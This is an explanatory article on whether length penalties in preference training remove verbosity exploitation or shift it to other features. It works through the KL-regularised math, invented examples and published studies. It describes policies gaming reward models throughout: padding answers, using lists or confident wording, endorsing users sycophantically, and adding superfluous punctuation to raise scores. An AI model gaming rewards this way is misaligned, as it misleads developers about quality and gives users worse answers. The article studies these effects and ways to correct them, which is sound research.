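# Does length control remove verbosity exploitation or shift it to other features?

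## What is length control, and what could go wrong with it?

Length control is any change to a language model's training or evaluation that aims to stop length itself from earning a higher score. It responds to a side effect of preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people, or models standing in for people, prefer. After this training, models wrote longer answers, and some of the extra text did not help the reader. Verbosity exploitation means gaining reward by writing more without making the answer better.

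Removing the reward for length is fairly easy, but predicting what the model will do afterwards is harder. It may write better answers, or the same answers in fewer words. Training may also push it towards bulleted lists, a confident tone or curt answers, if those now raise the reward as padding did.

### From pairs of answers to a trained policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a model on examples of instructions and good answers. They then fit a reward model to comparisons between answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and learns to produce ones that the reward model scores higher.

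For the comparisons, a model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a judge, who may be a person or another language model, picks the better one. From many such pairs developers fit the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard tool for the fitting is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that answer A beats answer B:

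P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the judges' actual choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, not the reason for a choice. If one judge picks a longer answer because it covers a case the shorter one missed, and another picks a longer answer because it looks like more work went into it, both choices move the reward model's scores in the same direction.

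In the third step the language model becomes the policy, the field's word for a rule that produces responses to prompts. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Since the reward model is only a rough copy of what people like, training without a brake ends in odd places. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, of a course that goes with the textbook, gives the example of a model that answers with the word "Javascript" again and again. The usual brake is the KL penalty. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from which training started, the reference policy, and maximise

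average score − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows as the trained policy produces more answers that the reference policy would rarely produce. The number β sets how strongly the penalty discourages drift from the reference policy. The penalty applies to all drift, not just changes in length, so it slows padding and real improvement alike.

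Research on length uses several methods for this last step, and some that bypass it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each answer's score with a learned forecast and raises the probability of answers that beat it, in small capped steps. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the forecast with the average score of a group of answers that the policy writes to the same prompt, and favours those that score above it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains on the preference pairs, widening the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected answer, measured relative to the reference policy. Best-of-N does not train the policy; the policy writes N answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

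### Why longer answers came to score higher

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the judges, because people find complex answers hard to check and long answers look thorough. Lambert gives a simpler explanation: average users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models, keep preferring longer and more complete answers, and developers train their models to match the average labeller.

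Fitting a reward model turns judges' preference for longer answers into a score, and training on that score then pushes length far beyond what any judge endorsed. A judge who prefers two paragraphs to one does not necessarily want eight. According to Wang and colleagues, repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases fill the extra space. In some training pipelines, length accounted for a large part of the measured gain.

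Newer methods have not solved this problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO raised the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 1,171 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,343 on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark. The problem also occurs in DPO, which does not use an explicit reward model. Before *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), researchers had studied length exploitation only in pipelines with such a model and did not know whether DPO was also susceptible. Wang and colleagues describe similar length-based shortcuts in DPO when training runs long enough.

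Still, added length can make a response better. A cake recipe that gives the oven temperature is longer than one that omits it, and more useful. Lambert cites Starling Beta, an open model that climbed ten places on Chatbot Arena after preference training, as a case where the added length helped the people rating it. Length is a surface feature, meaning a measurable property of a response that can vary without a change in quality, but it often varies with quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call such features partially informative in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Length is hard to correct for because a correction strong enough to remove all credit for length also removes credit for content that takes more words.

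### Where length can be controlled

The most direct way to act on length is through the reward. Developers subtract a length penalty, a fixed amount for each token. Lamparth and colleagues used the form

reward = reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

so that with λ set to 4, a 200-token answer loses eight points and a 100-token answer loses four. The charge for a needed warning is the same as for an empty sentence of equal length. Subtler versions exist. With the length-aware reward in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Qwen3-8B stayed at 1,178 tokens while its Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. So a large gain on a benchmark does not require longer answers. A score and a token count cannot show, though, whether the answers changed in some other way that the benchmark happens to favour.

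Developers can also correct the reward model before training the policy on it. A length-debiased reward model is one whose scores no longer correlate with length. One method estimates how strongly scores correlate with length on a fixed set of responses, called an audit set, and subtracts the estimated effect of length from the scores. This correction works on the audit set by construction, but the policy soon writes responses unlike those in the set, and the correction is not guaranteed to work on them. DPO has no separate reward model, so the correction has to be part of the training objective.

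The last place to control for length is the evaluation, where a correction leaves the policy unchanged. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the results of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The ordinary win rate is the average probability the judge gives that the tested model's answer is better. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression that explains the judge's preferences by the identity of the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. They then set the length term to zero to get the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long.

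To test how easily a developer could game each measure, they told the same GPT-4 model either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Its ordinary win rate was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one, while its length-controlled rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across models, the length-controlled ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.98 rather than 0.94. The correction plainly improves the measurement, but it leaves the detailed answers just as long, since it changes only how they are scored.

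An evaluation does affect the policy when developers use it to choose models. Dubois and colleagues found that the models that fell furthest in rank under length control were open models that had gone through preference training, which fits the suspicion that their developers had tuned them, knowingly or not, to a judge that favors long answers. In a more blatant case that Lambert recounts, Meta advertised its April 2025 launch of Llama 4 with a second place on Chatbot Arena, won by an experimental version that was tuned to the site's voters and gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The model Meta released ranked far lower. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 instead chose to release a version that did better on mathematics, code and reasoning over versions that scored highest with AI judges of chat. Picking the version with the highest length-controlled win rate is in effect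 a slow form of best-of-N, and it selects for whatever the judge still favors when lengths are equal.

### What can happen once length stops paying

Lamparth and colleagues sort the results of such a correction by whether the answers became better, by the standard that developers really care about, and whether some off-target feature shifted along the way. An off-target feature is a surface feature that the length control was not designed to change, such as the number of list items or the confidence of the wording. In plain words, the possibilities are these:

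| | Off-target features stay as they were | An off-target feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers improve | Removal | Mixed case |
| Answers are neither better nor worse | No effect | Substitution |
| Answers get worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

In the mixed case, which Lamparth and colleagues call "contaminated success", users are better off overall but the policy relies more on some other feature, and a developer who looks only at the improvement will miss this. The "no effect" cell can include a policy that now gives the same content in fewer words, which counts as a success only if the standard includes the reader's time. The right-hand column, read strictly, covers shifts in either direction, so it would also include a policy that dropped both its padding and its needless lists. People worry about a narrower kind of substitution, in which length control makes the policy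 exploit another feature more.

An example with invented answers and scores shows the difference. A user asks whether baking soda can replace baking powder. A good answer takes 25 words: "Yes, if the recipe contains something acidic, such as buttermilk or yogurt. Use about a third as much soda as the recipe gives for powder."

The padded answer gives the same advice in 75 words: "Great question! Baking soda and baking powder are both popular leavening agents, and many home bakers wonder about the difference. The good news is that yes, you can, if the recipe contains something acidic, such as buttermilk or yogurt. In that case, use about a third as much soda as the recipe gives for powder. In summary, baking soda can replace baking powder as long as the recipe contains an acid. Happy baking, and enjoy!"

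The formatted answer is back to 25 words:

> - **Verdict:** yes, you can!
> - **Key factor:** acidity
> - **Examples:** buttermilk, yogurt
> - **Key ratio:** one third
> - **Pro tip:** always measure carefully
> - **Result:** perfect, fluffy baking every time

It looks organised, but it leaves out the "if", and the reader has to guess what the third is a third of. The curt ten-word answer, "Yes, absolutely. Just swap one for the other, equal amounts", is wrong.

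Suppose the reward model scores longer responses higher, raises scores slightly for lists, and lowers them little, if at all, for unjustified certainty. The scores might then be as follows, first with no length penalty and then with two different per-word penalties.

| Answer | Words | No penalty | 0.02 per word | 0.06 per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 25 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Padded | 75 | **5.8** | 4.3 | 1.3 |
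| Formatted | 25 | 5.3 | **4.8** | 3.8 |
| Curt | 10 | 4.6 | 4.4 | **4.0** |

Without a penalty, training pushes the policy towards the padded answer. The small penalty ranks the formatted answer first, which is substitution. The large penalty ranks the curt answer first, which is overcorrection, because brevity itself is now rewarded. No penalty of any size ranks the good answer first, because the formatted answer is exactly as long and starts with a higher score. If the reward model had scored the formatted answer at 4.7, below the good one, the small penalty would have ranked the good answer first, which would count as removal.

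Real cases are harder to classify. The curt answer is shorter than the good one but also more confident, so on its own it could be a sign of overcorrection or substitution. Only averages over many prompts, before and after length control, can separate the two. Lists can also help readers. Lambert shows preference-trained models making the same facts easier to read by organizing them under headings and numbered points. For the baking question, a bulleted answer that keeps the "if" and clearly says how much soda to use would be a mixed case. It serves the cook better than the padded version, but the policy learns to use bullets for questions that need only a sentence.

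## Why would removing one rewarded feature push a policy towards another?

A length penalty changes only the reward for length, so each extra list item or confident phrase is rewarded as before. The policy can still start using more of them because of how features correlate in the reference policy's answers, or because of how far training allows the policy to drift from the reference policy. A short calculation of the policy that training produces shows how.

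### Where training with a KL penalty ends up

The training objective, average score minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy gives every answer the probability

reference probability × exp(score / β) / Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the policy writes, of log(policy probability / reference probability). Putting this into the objective and gathering terms gives

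−β × KL(policy, solution) + β × log Z

The second term is the same for every policy. The first is never positive and reaches zero only when the policy equals the solution, so no other policy does as well. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through statistical physics and control theory, and notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. DPO is also based on this formula, so the argument applies there too, at least roughly. Actual training runs stop short of the exact solution, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

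Z cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's. How much more often the policy writes one answer than another therefore depends only on their reference probabilities and the gap between their scores. Take the four invented answers about baking soda again, and suppose that the reference policy writes each of them a quarter of the time and that β is 1. The trained policy then writes them in these proportions:

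| Answer | No penalty | 0.02 per word | 0.06 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 19% | 25% | 24% |
| Padded | 42% | 20% | 3% |
| Formatted | 26% | 33% | 33% |
| Curt | 13% | 22% | 40% |

The small penalty lowers the padded answer's share by 22 percentage points and raises the shares of the other three. The formatted answer becomes more common even though its score drops from 5.3 to 4.8, because the padded answer's score drops further. The good answer also becomes more common. The formatted answer gains no new advantage over it, staying 1.35 times as common under any length penalty, because the two are equally long.

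The large penalty does nothing more for the formatted answer. Without a penalty the average answer has 44 words, so 25 words is short. Under the large penalty the average is 20, and 25 words is long. The general rule is that a small increase in the charge per word changes the average of any other feature by

−(covariance of the feature with length) / β

for each unit of the increase. Covariance is positive when a feature tends to be high in longer answers and negative when it tends to be high in shorter ones. The covariance that counts here is the one among answers that the current policy writes to the same prompt, so it can change sign as the penalty grows.

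### Taking length out of a reward model

A reward model has no separate entry for length that a developer could delete. Lamparth and colleagues therefore define its linear reliance on a feature by a regression. On the audit set, they write the score as

score = w₁ × length + w₂ × second feature + … + remainder

and choose the weights that leave the smallest average squared remainder. In matrix form the weights are E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ × score], where Φ is the column of feature values for an answer and E is the average over the audit set. Each weight is the reward model's linear reliance on that feature.

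A feature can correlate with reward without being rewarded itself. If a reward model gave credit only for list items, longer answers would still score higher on average, because they tend to contain more items. A regression that includes both features would give length a weight of zero.

The correction subtracts w₁ × length from every score. Repeating the regression on the corrected scores gives a length weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. The simple length penalty has the same form, except that the developer picks the coefficient instead of estimating it. After either correction, each extra list item adds exactly as much to the score as before.

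Some prompts attract both long answers and high scores. A regression over all prompts together can give a misleading estimate because it mixes that pattern with differences between answers to the same prompt. Only the differences within a prompt affect the policy. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave the policy unchanged, because Z would cancel the addition. Lamparth and colleagues avoid this problem with a version of the regression that first subtracts each prompt's averages.

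A curved relation between score and length is harder to handle because the weight depends on which answers are in the audit set. In one of their simulations, the score fell with length among very short answers and rose after that. An audit set centred on answers of ordinary length gave length a weight of +1.0, and one centred on much shorter answers gave −1.4. Subtracting the negative weight would have increased the reward for longer answers.

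### An example with three features

Lamparth and colleagues also use a simple model that describes each answer by its length, a second surface feature, and its quality. In the reference policy's answers, all three are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model gives each feature a weight of 1, and β is 1.

Multiplying a bell curve by exp(score / β) slides it along without changing its width. The averages after training are

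covariance matrix × weights / β

where the covariance matrix holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Assume that the second feature has no covariance with quality. Its average after training is then 1, from its own reward, plus its covariance with length, from the reward for length. Once the correction sets the weight on length to 0, only its own reward is left.

| Covariance of second feature with length | Average before correction | Average after correction |
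|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

In the top row, the reward for length had been suppressing the second feature, because longer answers tended to have less of it. Removing that reward lets the feature rise to the level that its own reward supports. In the bottom row, the second feature loses the boost it had been getting from the reward for length, since longer answers tended to have more of it.

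The same arithmetic applies to quality. If longer answers tend to be better, with a covariance of +0.5, the correction lowers quality from 1.5 to 1.0. This overcorrection happens even though the developer measured the weight on length perfectly and did not change the reward for quality. If the covariance is −0.5, the correction raises quality from 0.5 to 1.0.

Length falls by exactly 1 in all these cases, but not always to zero. When length has a covariance of +0.5 with both other features, it falls from 2.0 to 1.0. The policy still writes longer answers than the reference policy did, because the features that are still rewarded take up space. Answers that remain long after a correction therefore don't prove that the correction failed.

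So at a fixed β, length control should reduce features that accompany length and increase features that trade off against it. This goes against the common worry that a policy which can no longer pad will write more lists instead. Lamparth and colleagues point out that an answer's length limits how many bullets, headers, exclamation marks and similar items it can contain. A policy that writes less will probably write fewer bullets in total, though it may still write more of them per hundred words, and a researcher who reports only one of these measures could miss the change in the other.

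Confident wording is more likely to increase, because hedging takes words. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with a length penalty, its stated confidence rose. Sycophancy, or siding with users whether or not they are right, may also be more common in shorter answers. The same researchers examined 14,375 answers by eight models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask if they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. By the rule above, a length penalty should make such endorsements somewhat more common. This is only a forecast, because a developer will be training a different model from the ones studied.

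A rise in a feature does not show that the policy is exploiting it, either. In the example, the change in the second feature's average is minus its covariance with length, times length's former weight, divided by β. This change does not depend on the second feature's own weight. Suppose the reward model gives no reward for confident wording, and confident wording has a covariance of −0.5 with length. The correction then returns its average from −0.5 to the reference policy's level of 0. I would want to see that confident wording earns reward at equal length before calling its rise an exploit.

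Lamparth and colleagues' categories cover shifts in either direction, so a case can count as harmful substitution even when no feature rises. In their simulated example, length and a second surface feature have a covariance of +0.5. With β at 4, the correction reduces length, but it also lowers the second feature by 0.156 and the true reward by 0.094. Most people would call this overcorrection, since no exploit has grown.

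### The same β or the same amount of drift

In the table's row for uncorrelated features, removing the reward for length did not change the other features. This result depends on keeping β fixed. Without that reward, the trained policy stays closer to the reference policy, and a developer may then lower β to let it move further away.

When the features are uncorrelated, the KL divergence in this model is half the sum of the squared averages. It is 1.5 when all three averages are 1, and 1.0 once length is back at 0. To return to 1.5, the developer has to lower β from 1 to about 0.82, which raises both remaining averages by a factor of √1.5, from 1.0 to about 1.22. Pressure does move from length to the other features in this sense, because the same amount of drift is divided among fewer rewarded features. But quality is one of those features, and the drift is divided in proportion to the weights.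 If quality had a much larger weight than the second feature, most of the extra drift would go into better answers.

Comparing policies at equal KL divergence can also remove most of a fall in the second feature. With a covariance of +0.5 between length and the second feature, and no other covariances, the second feature dropped from 1.5 to 1.0 at fixed β, but it drops only to 1.41 at equal KL divergence. Two teams could therefore apply the same correction to the same reward model and disagree about whether the use of lists fell, only because one held β fixed and the other compared policies at equal KL divergence.

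Some algorithms make this adjustment automatically. PPO implementations often divide rewards by their standard deviation over a batch to keep training stable, and the original form of GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group of answers. If the algorithm does not divide the KL penalty by the same number, a smaller spread of rewards acts like a smaller β. In the uncorrelated example, removing length cuts the standard deviation of the reward from √3 to √2, so dividing by it raises the remaining weights by a factor of √1.5, the same 22% increase. The match is exact because the KL divergence in this model equals the variance of the reward divided by 2β².

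A penalty that overshoots has the opposite effect. If it changes the weight on length from +1 to −2, the standard deviation of the reward rises to √6, and dividing by it shrinks the weights on quality and the second feature by 29%. The policy then learns mostly to be brief. Even an exact correction can increase the standard deviation. Lamparth and colleagues give a case in which length has a weight of 0.5 and covariances of −0.6 and −0.4 with two other features of weight 1. Removing length raises the variance of the reward from 1.25 to 2, because length had been partly cancelling the other two.

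For this reason they recommend reporting the scale of the reward before and after a correction, and they define a version of the correction that restores the old scale on the audit set. Running the policy at several values of β can also show whether a feature moved because of its link with length or because everything left in the reward gained influence. Neither check is complete if the algorithm keeps rescaling rewards during training, since the spread of rewards then depends on what the policy is currently writing.

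### What image classifiers did when researchers removed a shortcut

Image classification researchers were familiar with the idea that suppressing one easy cue strengthens another before anyone applied it to length. In that field, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the right label in the training images but not in general. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit others, which may be unknown.

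In the best-known experiment, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2023) built a set of images called UrbanCars by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding an object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each car. The classifier had to say whether the car was an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training images, the background and the object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. Among cars of the same type, the two cues were independent.

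Ordinary training gave 97.6% accuracy on images like those in the training set. Accuracy was 15 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11 points lower when only the object was, and 69 points lower when both were. Li and colleagues then tried four methods that use labels for a shortcut to correct for it. When given labels for only one of the two cues, every method increased the accuracy drop from the other by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. At worst, correcting for the object increased the drop from a misleading background from 15 points to 60. With labels for both cues, all four methods reduced both drops.

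In all eight runs with labels for one cue, though, the loss on images where both cues misled got smaller. That would be odd if the classifier had simply replaced one shortcut with a stronger one. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation. In a simple linear model of a classifier, training on images in which one shortcut varies at random removes the weight on that shortcut and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. Some images then lose the accidental support that the removed shortcut gave them.

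Suppose the shape of the car counts for 2 points, the background for 1.5 and the object for 3. On an image where only the object misleads, the right answer wins by a margin of 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. Removing the background's contribution changes the margin to 2 − 3 = −1, so the classifier gets the image wrong. A test would then show greater reliance on the object, though the object still counts for 3 points. Where both cues mislead, the same removal raises the margin from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images never falls as the correction covers more shortcuts.

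Alavi's experiments mostly agree with his theory. With photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, some with a watermark, correcting for the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misled, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. The drop can be much larger with more shortcuts. In a test with eight artificial shortcuts, correcting for four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only some of the other four misled. Alavi's theory concerns edited images, whereas Li and colleagues' methods that use labels mostly reweight or resample the data, so the theory may not account for all of their result. It does show that a bigger loss of accuracy from a shortcut does not prove that the shortcut has gained weight, just as a rise in confident wording does not prove that confidence is rewarded.

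For length control, the precedent supports the general warning better than any particular forecast, because a classifier reads cues in existing images while a policy produces the features of its own answers. In UrbanCars, correcting for one cue changed the errors on the other even though the two cues were independent given the type of car. By contrast, in the three-feature example, a second feature with no link to length does not change at fixed β. To predict which way a policy will move, a developer needs the covariances in their own reference policy, which image-classification experiments cannot provide.

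The classifiers understate the problem in one respect. Alavi's model classifies every group correctly once the real cue outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, so small leftover weights are harmless there, but a policy has no such threshold. In the three-feature example, a feature's own reward shifts that feature's average by its weight divided by β, so at β = 0.1, a weight of only 0.1 shifts the average by a full standard deviation.

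The closest parallel to a classifier is the reward model, which also learns from labelled examples. Its other weights depend on how developers correct for length. Subtraction leaves them unchanged, but if developers hide length from the reward model and refit it to the same judgments, features correlated with length can take on some of its weight. In the three-feature example, with a covariance of +0.5 between length and the second feature and none elsewhere, the second feature's weight would rise from 1 to 1.5. The trained policy would then keep that feature at 1.5 instead of letting it fall to 1.0. Fitting the reward model only to pairs of equally long answers avoids this, because neither answer has a length advantage that could affect the weight on lists.

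## How much of the gain from preference training was length?

The three-feature example gave length and quality equal weights in the reward. Real reward models can weight length much more heavily. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that on one dataset, nearly all the reward a policy gained in training came from writing longer answers. On two others, the shares were about three quarters and about half.

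They trained Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, with PPO on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to questions that call for long responses. Stack takes technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as preferred. RLCD contains conversations with two replies written by a language model, which was instructed to make one of them worse, for example by being unhelpful. PPO raised reward and length on all three. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

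### Comparing answers of about the same length

To measure how much of the reward gain depended on length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. In an invented example with two buckets, 90 of 100 answers before training are short and score 0 on average, and 10 are long and average 1.0. After training, 10 are short and average 0.1, and 90 are long and average 1.1. The overall average rises by 0.9, from 0.1 to 1.0, but the average within each bucket rises by only 0.1. Improvement within buckets therefore accounts for 11% of the gain, and the rest comes from writing long answers more often.

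The real results were:

| Dataset | Total gain in reward | Gain within buckets | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because the policy's answers had become so long that few length buckets held many answers from both before and after training. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty, which kept the average answer at 120 tokens, the share rose to 15%, but the total gain was only 0.20. The Stack figure has a different problem, because answers there started close to the maximum length and had little room to grow. All three figures are shares of the gain in a reward model's score, so they do not measure how much of the extra text was useful to a reader.

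The preference labels favoured longer answers only mildly, choosing the longer one in 56% of pairs on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models' scores tracked length much more closely. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training. The reward models' predictions stayed uncertain for most pairs, and the confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even when the label favoured the shorter one. Length seems to have been an easy cue in data that was otherwise hard to learn from, much like the backgrounds in the image experiments.

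PPO does not lengthen answers by itself. It did not make them longer with a harmlessness reward model that scored longer answers slightly lower. DPO also lengthened answers on all three helpfulness datasets, though less than PPO did.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The target length was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 120 on RLCD and 250 on Stack. On WebGPT, an answer of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens gets 0.5. For comparison, a baseline with no training kept the longest of eight answers drawn from the reference policy.

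The judge was AlpacaFarm, a panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. The table gives each policy's win rate against the reference policy on 500 prompts per dataset, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% (230) | 63% (94) | 58% (257) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 64% (98) | 59% (252) |
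| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 51% (163) | 58% (248) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 52% (117) | 57% (249) |

A reward based only on length, with no information about quality, did about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues accept that the judge may be biased toward long answers, which could explain part of this result. It can't explain all of it, because on WebGPT the policy trained on length won more often than the longest of eight answers (56% against 48%), even though its answers were shorter on average (118 tokens against 141).

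Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discourages padding by repetition. Repetitive text is unlike what the reference policy writes, so the penalty pushes the policy to reach the target length in some other way, such as by describing more. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation, since on WebGPT and RLCD they produced much longer answers that won less often.

The exact solution in the previous section would not have predicted the WebGPT result, because under it a reward for length alone changes only how often each length occurs. Picking the longest of eight also changes only how often each length occurs. In real training, though, an update for one prompt also changes the answers to others, so the policy may have learned to explain more in general. Some of the difference could also come from the spread of lengths, since the formula's reward falls above 156 tokens and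 picking the longest of eight has no such limit. To the extent that the policy did learn to explain more, the length reward improved a feature that is not in the formula, and removing the reward could lose that improvement along with the padding.

### Early attempts to hold length down

The length penalty in these experiments had the form

reward = reward-model score + (1 − length / N) × σ

where N was close to the reference policy's average length and σ was a running estimate of the standard deviation of the scores. On WebGPT and Stack, training with this penalty failed, in the sense that the reward never rose. On RLCD it produced answers of 72 tokens instead of 94, and the judge preferred them to those of ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. The reference policy managed 37% against the same opponent. By that rough comparison, the penalised policy kept about half of the improvement while adding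 13 tokens to the average answer instead of 35.

Other changes worked better on WebGPT. Rescaling the rewards by their running mean and standard deviation cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and leaving long answers out of training cut it to 127. These policies won 49% and 48% of comparisons with ordinary PPO, too close to 50% to count as a loss. So removing about 100 of the 130 tokens that PPO had added on WebGPT made almost no difference to this judge's preferences. The same rescaling barely shortened answers on Stack and did measurably worse there. None of these changes to PPO worked on all three datasets, and all of them left answers longer than the reference policy's. Only balancing the preference pairs by length, a change to the data, made answers shorter than the reference policy's, and only on Stack.

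The failed runs may say as much about the form of the penalty as about the reward model. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, subtracting a length term from the reward led to rapid shortening and a lower task reward at every strength tried. A policy can earn such a term by being brief, however bad the answer. The length-aware reward in that paper instead multiplies the score by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

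so a short answer with a score near zero gains almost nothing from its brevity. The number α sets the strength of the control.

### What people preferred after an adjustment for length

Results from human raters three years earlier were less extreme. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. According to OpenAI's own account of the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models converged on the longest length allowed. A statistical adjustment for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the model's summaries to the posters' own by about five percentage points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between the largest model trained on human feedback (6.7 billion parameters) and a model of the same size trained only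 on examples.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that their reward model favored length more than people did. When someone had improved a summary by editing it and made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. At least part of what the policy gained from length therefore did not reflect human preferences.

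*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed human figures. It compared policies trained on human judgments with policies trained on a language model's judgments, using human raters to rank their answers against the reference policy's. The last column below gives the part of each lead over 50% that disappeared after adjusting for length.

| Task and source of feedback | Raw win rate | Adjusted win rate | Lead lost |
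|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, AI feedback | 71% | 59% | 57% |
| Summaries, human feedback | 73% | 61% | 52% |
| Helpful dialogue, AI feedback | 63% | 61% | 15% |
| Helpful dialogue, human feedback | 64% | 61% | 21% |

Adjusting for length removed more than half of the lead on summaries but left most of it in dialogue. For harmlessness, where raters judged each answer separately, the adjustment raised the scores slightly, from 76% to 78% with human feedback and from 88% to 91% with AI feedback. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, Lee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from either kind of training after correcting for length.

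The adjusted figures are not very stable. In another experiment on summaries by Lee and colleagues, the policy trained on human feedback won 74% of comparisons with the reference policy before adjustment and 67% after, so its lead over 50% shrank by 29% instead of 52%. Summaries from the trained policies also often ended in superfluous periods or spaces, possibly because these raised the reward. Lee and colleagues deleted them before the evaluation, so the raters never saw this effect of training.

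### What the adjustment may take away

For each pair of policies, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from a single input, the ratio of the two answers' lengths. They then used it to predict the win rate for answers of equal length. The regression does not account for what the extra text in a longer answer contains.

The trained policies wrote summaries of about 160 characters, against 132 for the reference policy. The difference is enough to fit "and I'm the one who ended it", which could be the most important fact in a post about a breakup. If raters choose the longer summary because it includes that fact, the regression attributes their preference to length, and the adjustment subtracts the value of the fact along with any preference for length itself. The adjusted result estimates how the policies would compare if their summaries were the same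 length. That is useful if readers have a fixed amount of time, but it does not measure how much of the original lead was bias.

The adjustment for length can also be too small. In dialogue, raters might have rewarded added detail and disliked added padding. These effects would partly cancel in the regression, leaving a small adjustment even though both mattered. Lee and colleagues call their method imperfect and suggest training all the policies to write at similar lengths instead.

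*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows how misleading the raw correlation between length and score can be. Six model configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and models graded the answers against official answers or scoring rules. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But when Lin compared two groups of configurations, one of which wrote 2.3 times as much as the other, their average scores were practically the same, at 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks. Longer answers to a given question scored higher because they tended to be more complete, not because the graders rewarded length itself. Adjusting the scores for length by regression would have penalized that completeness.

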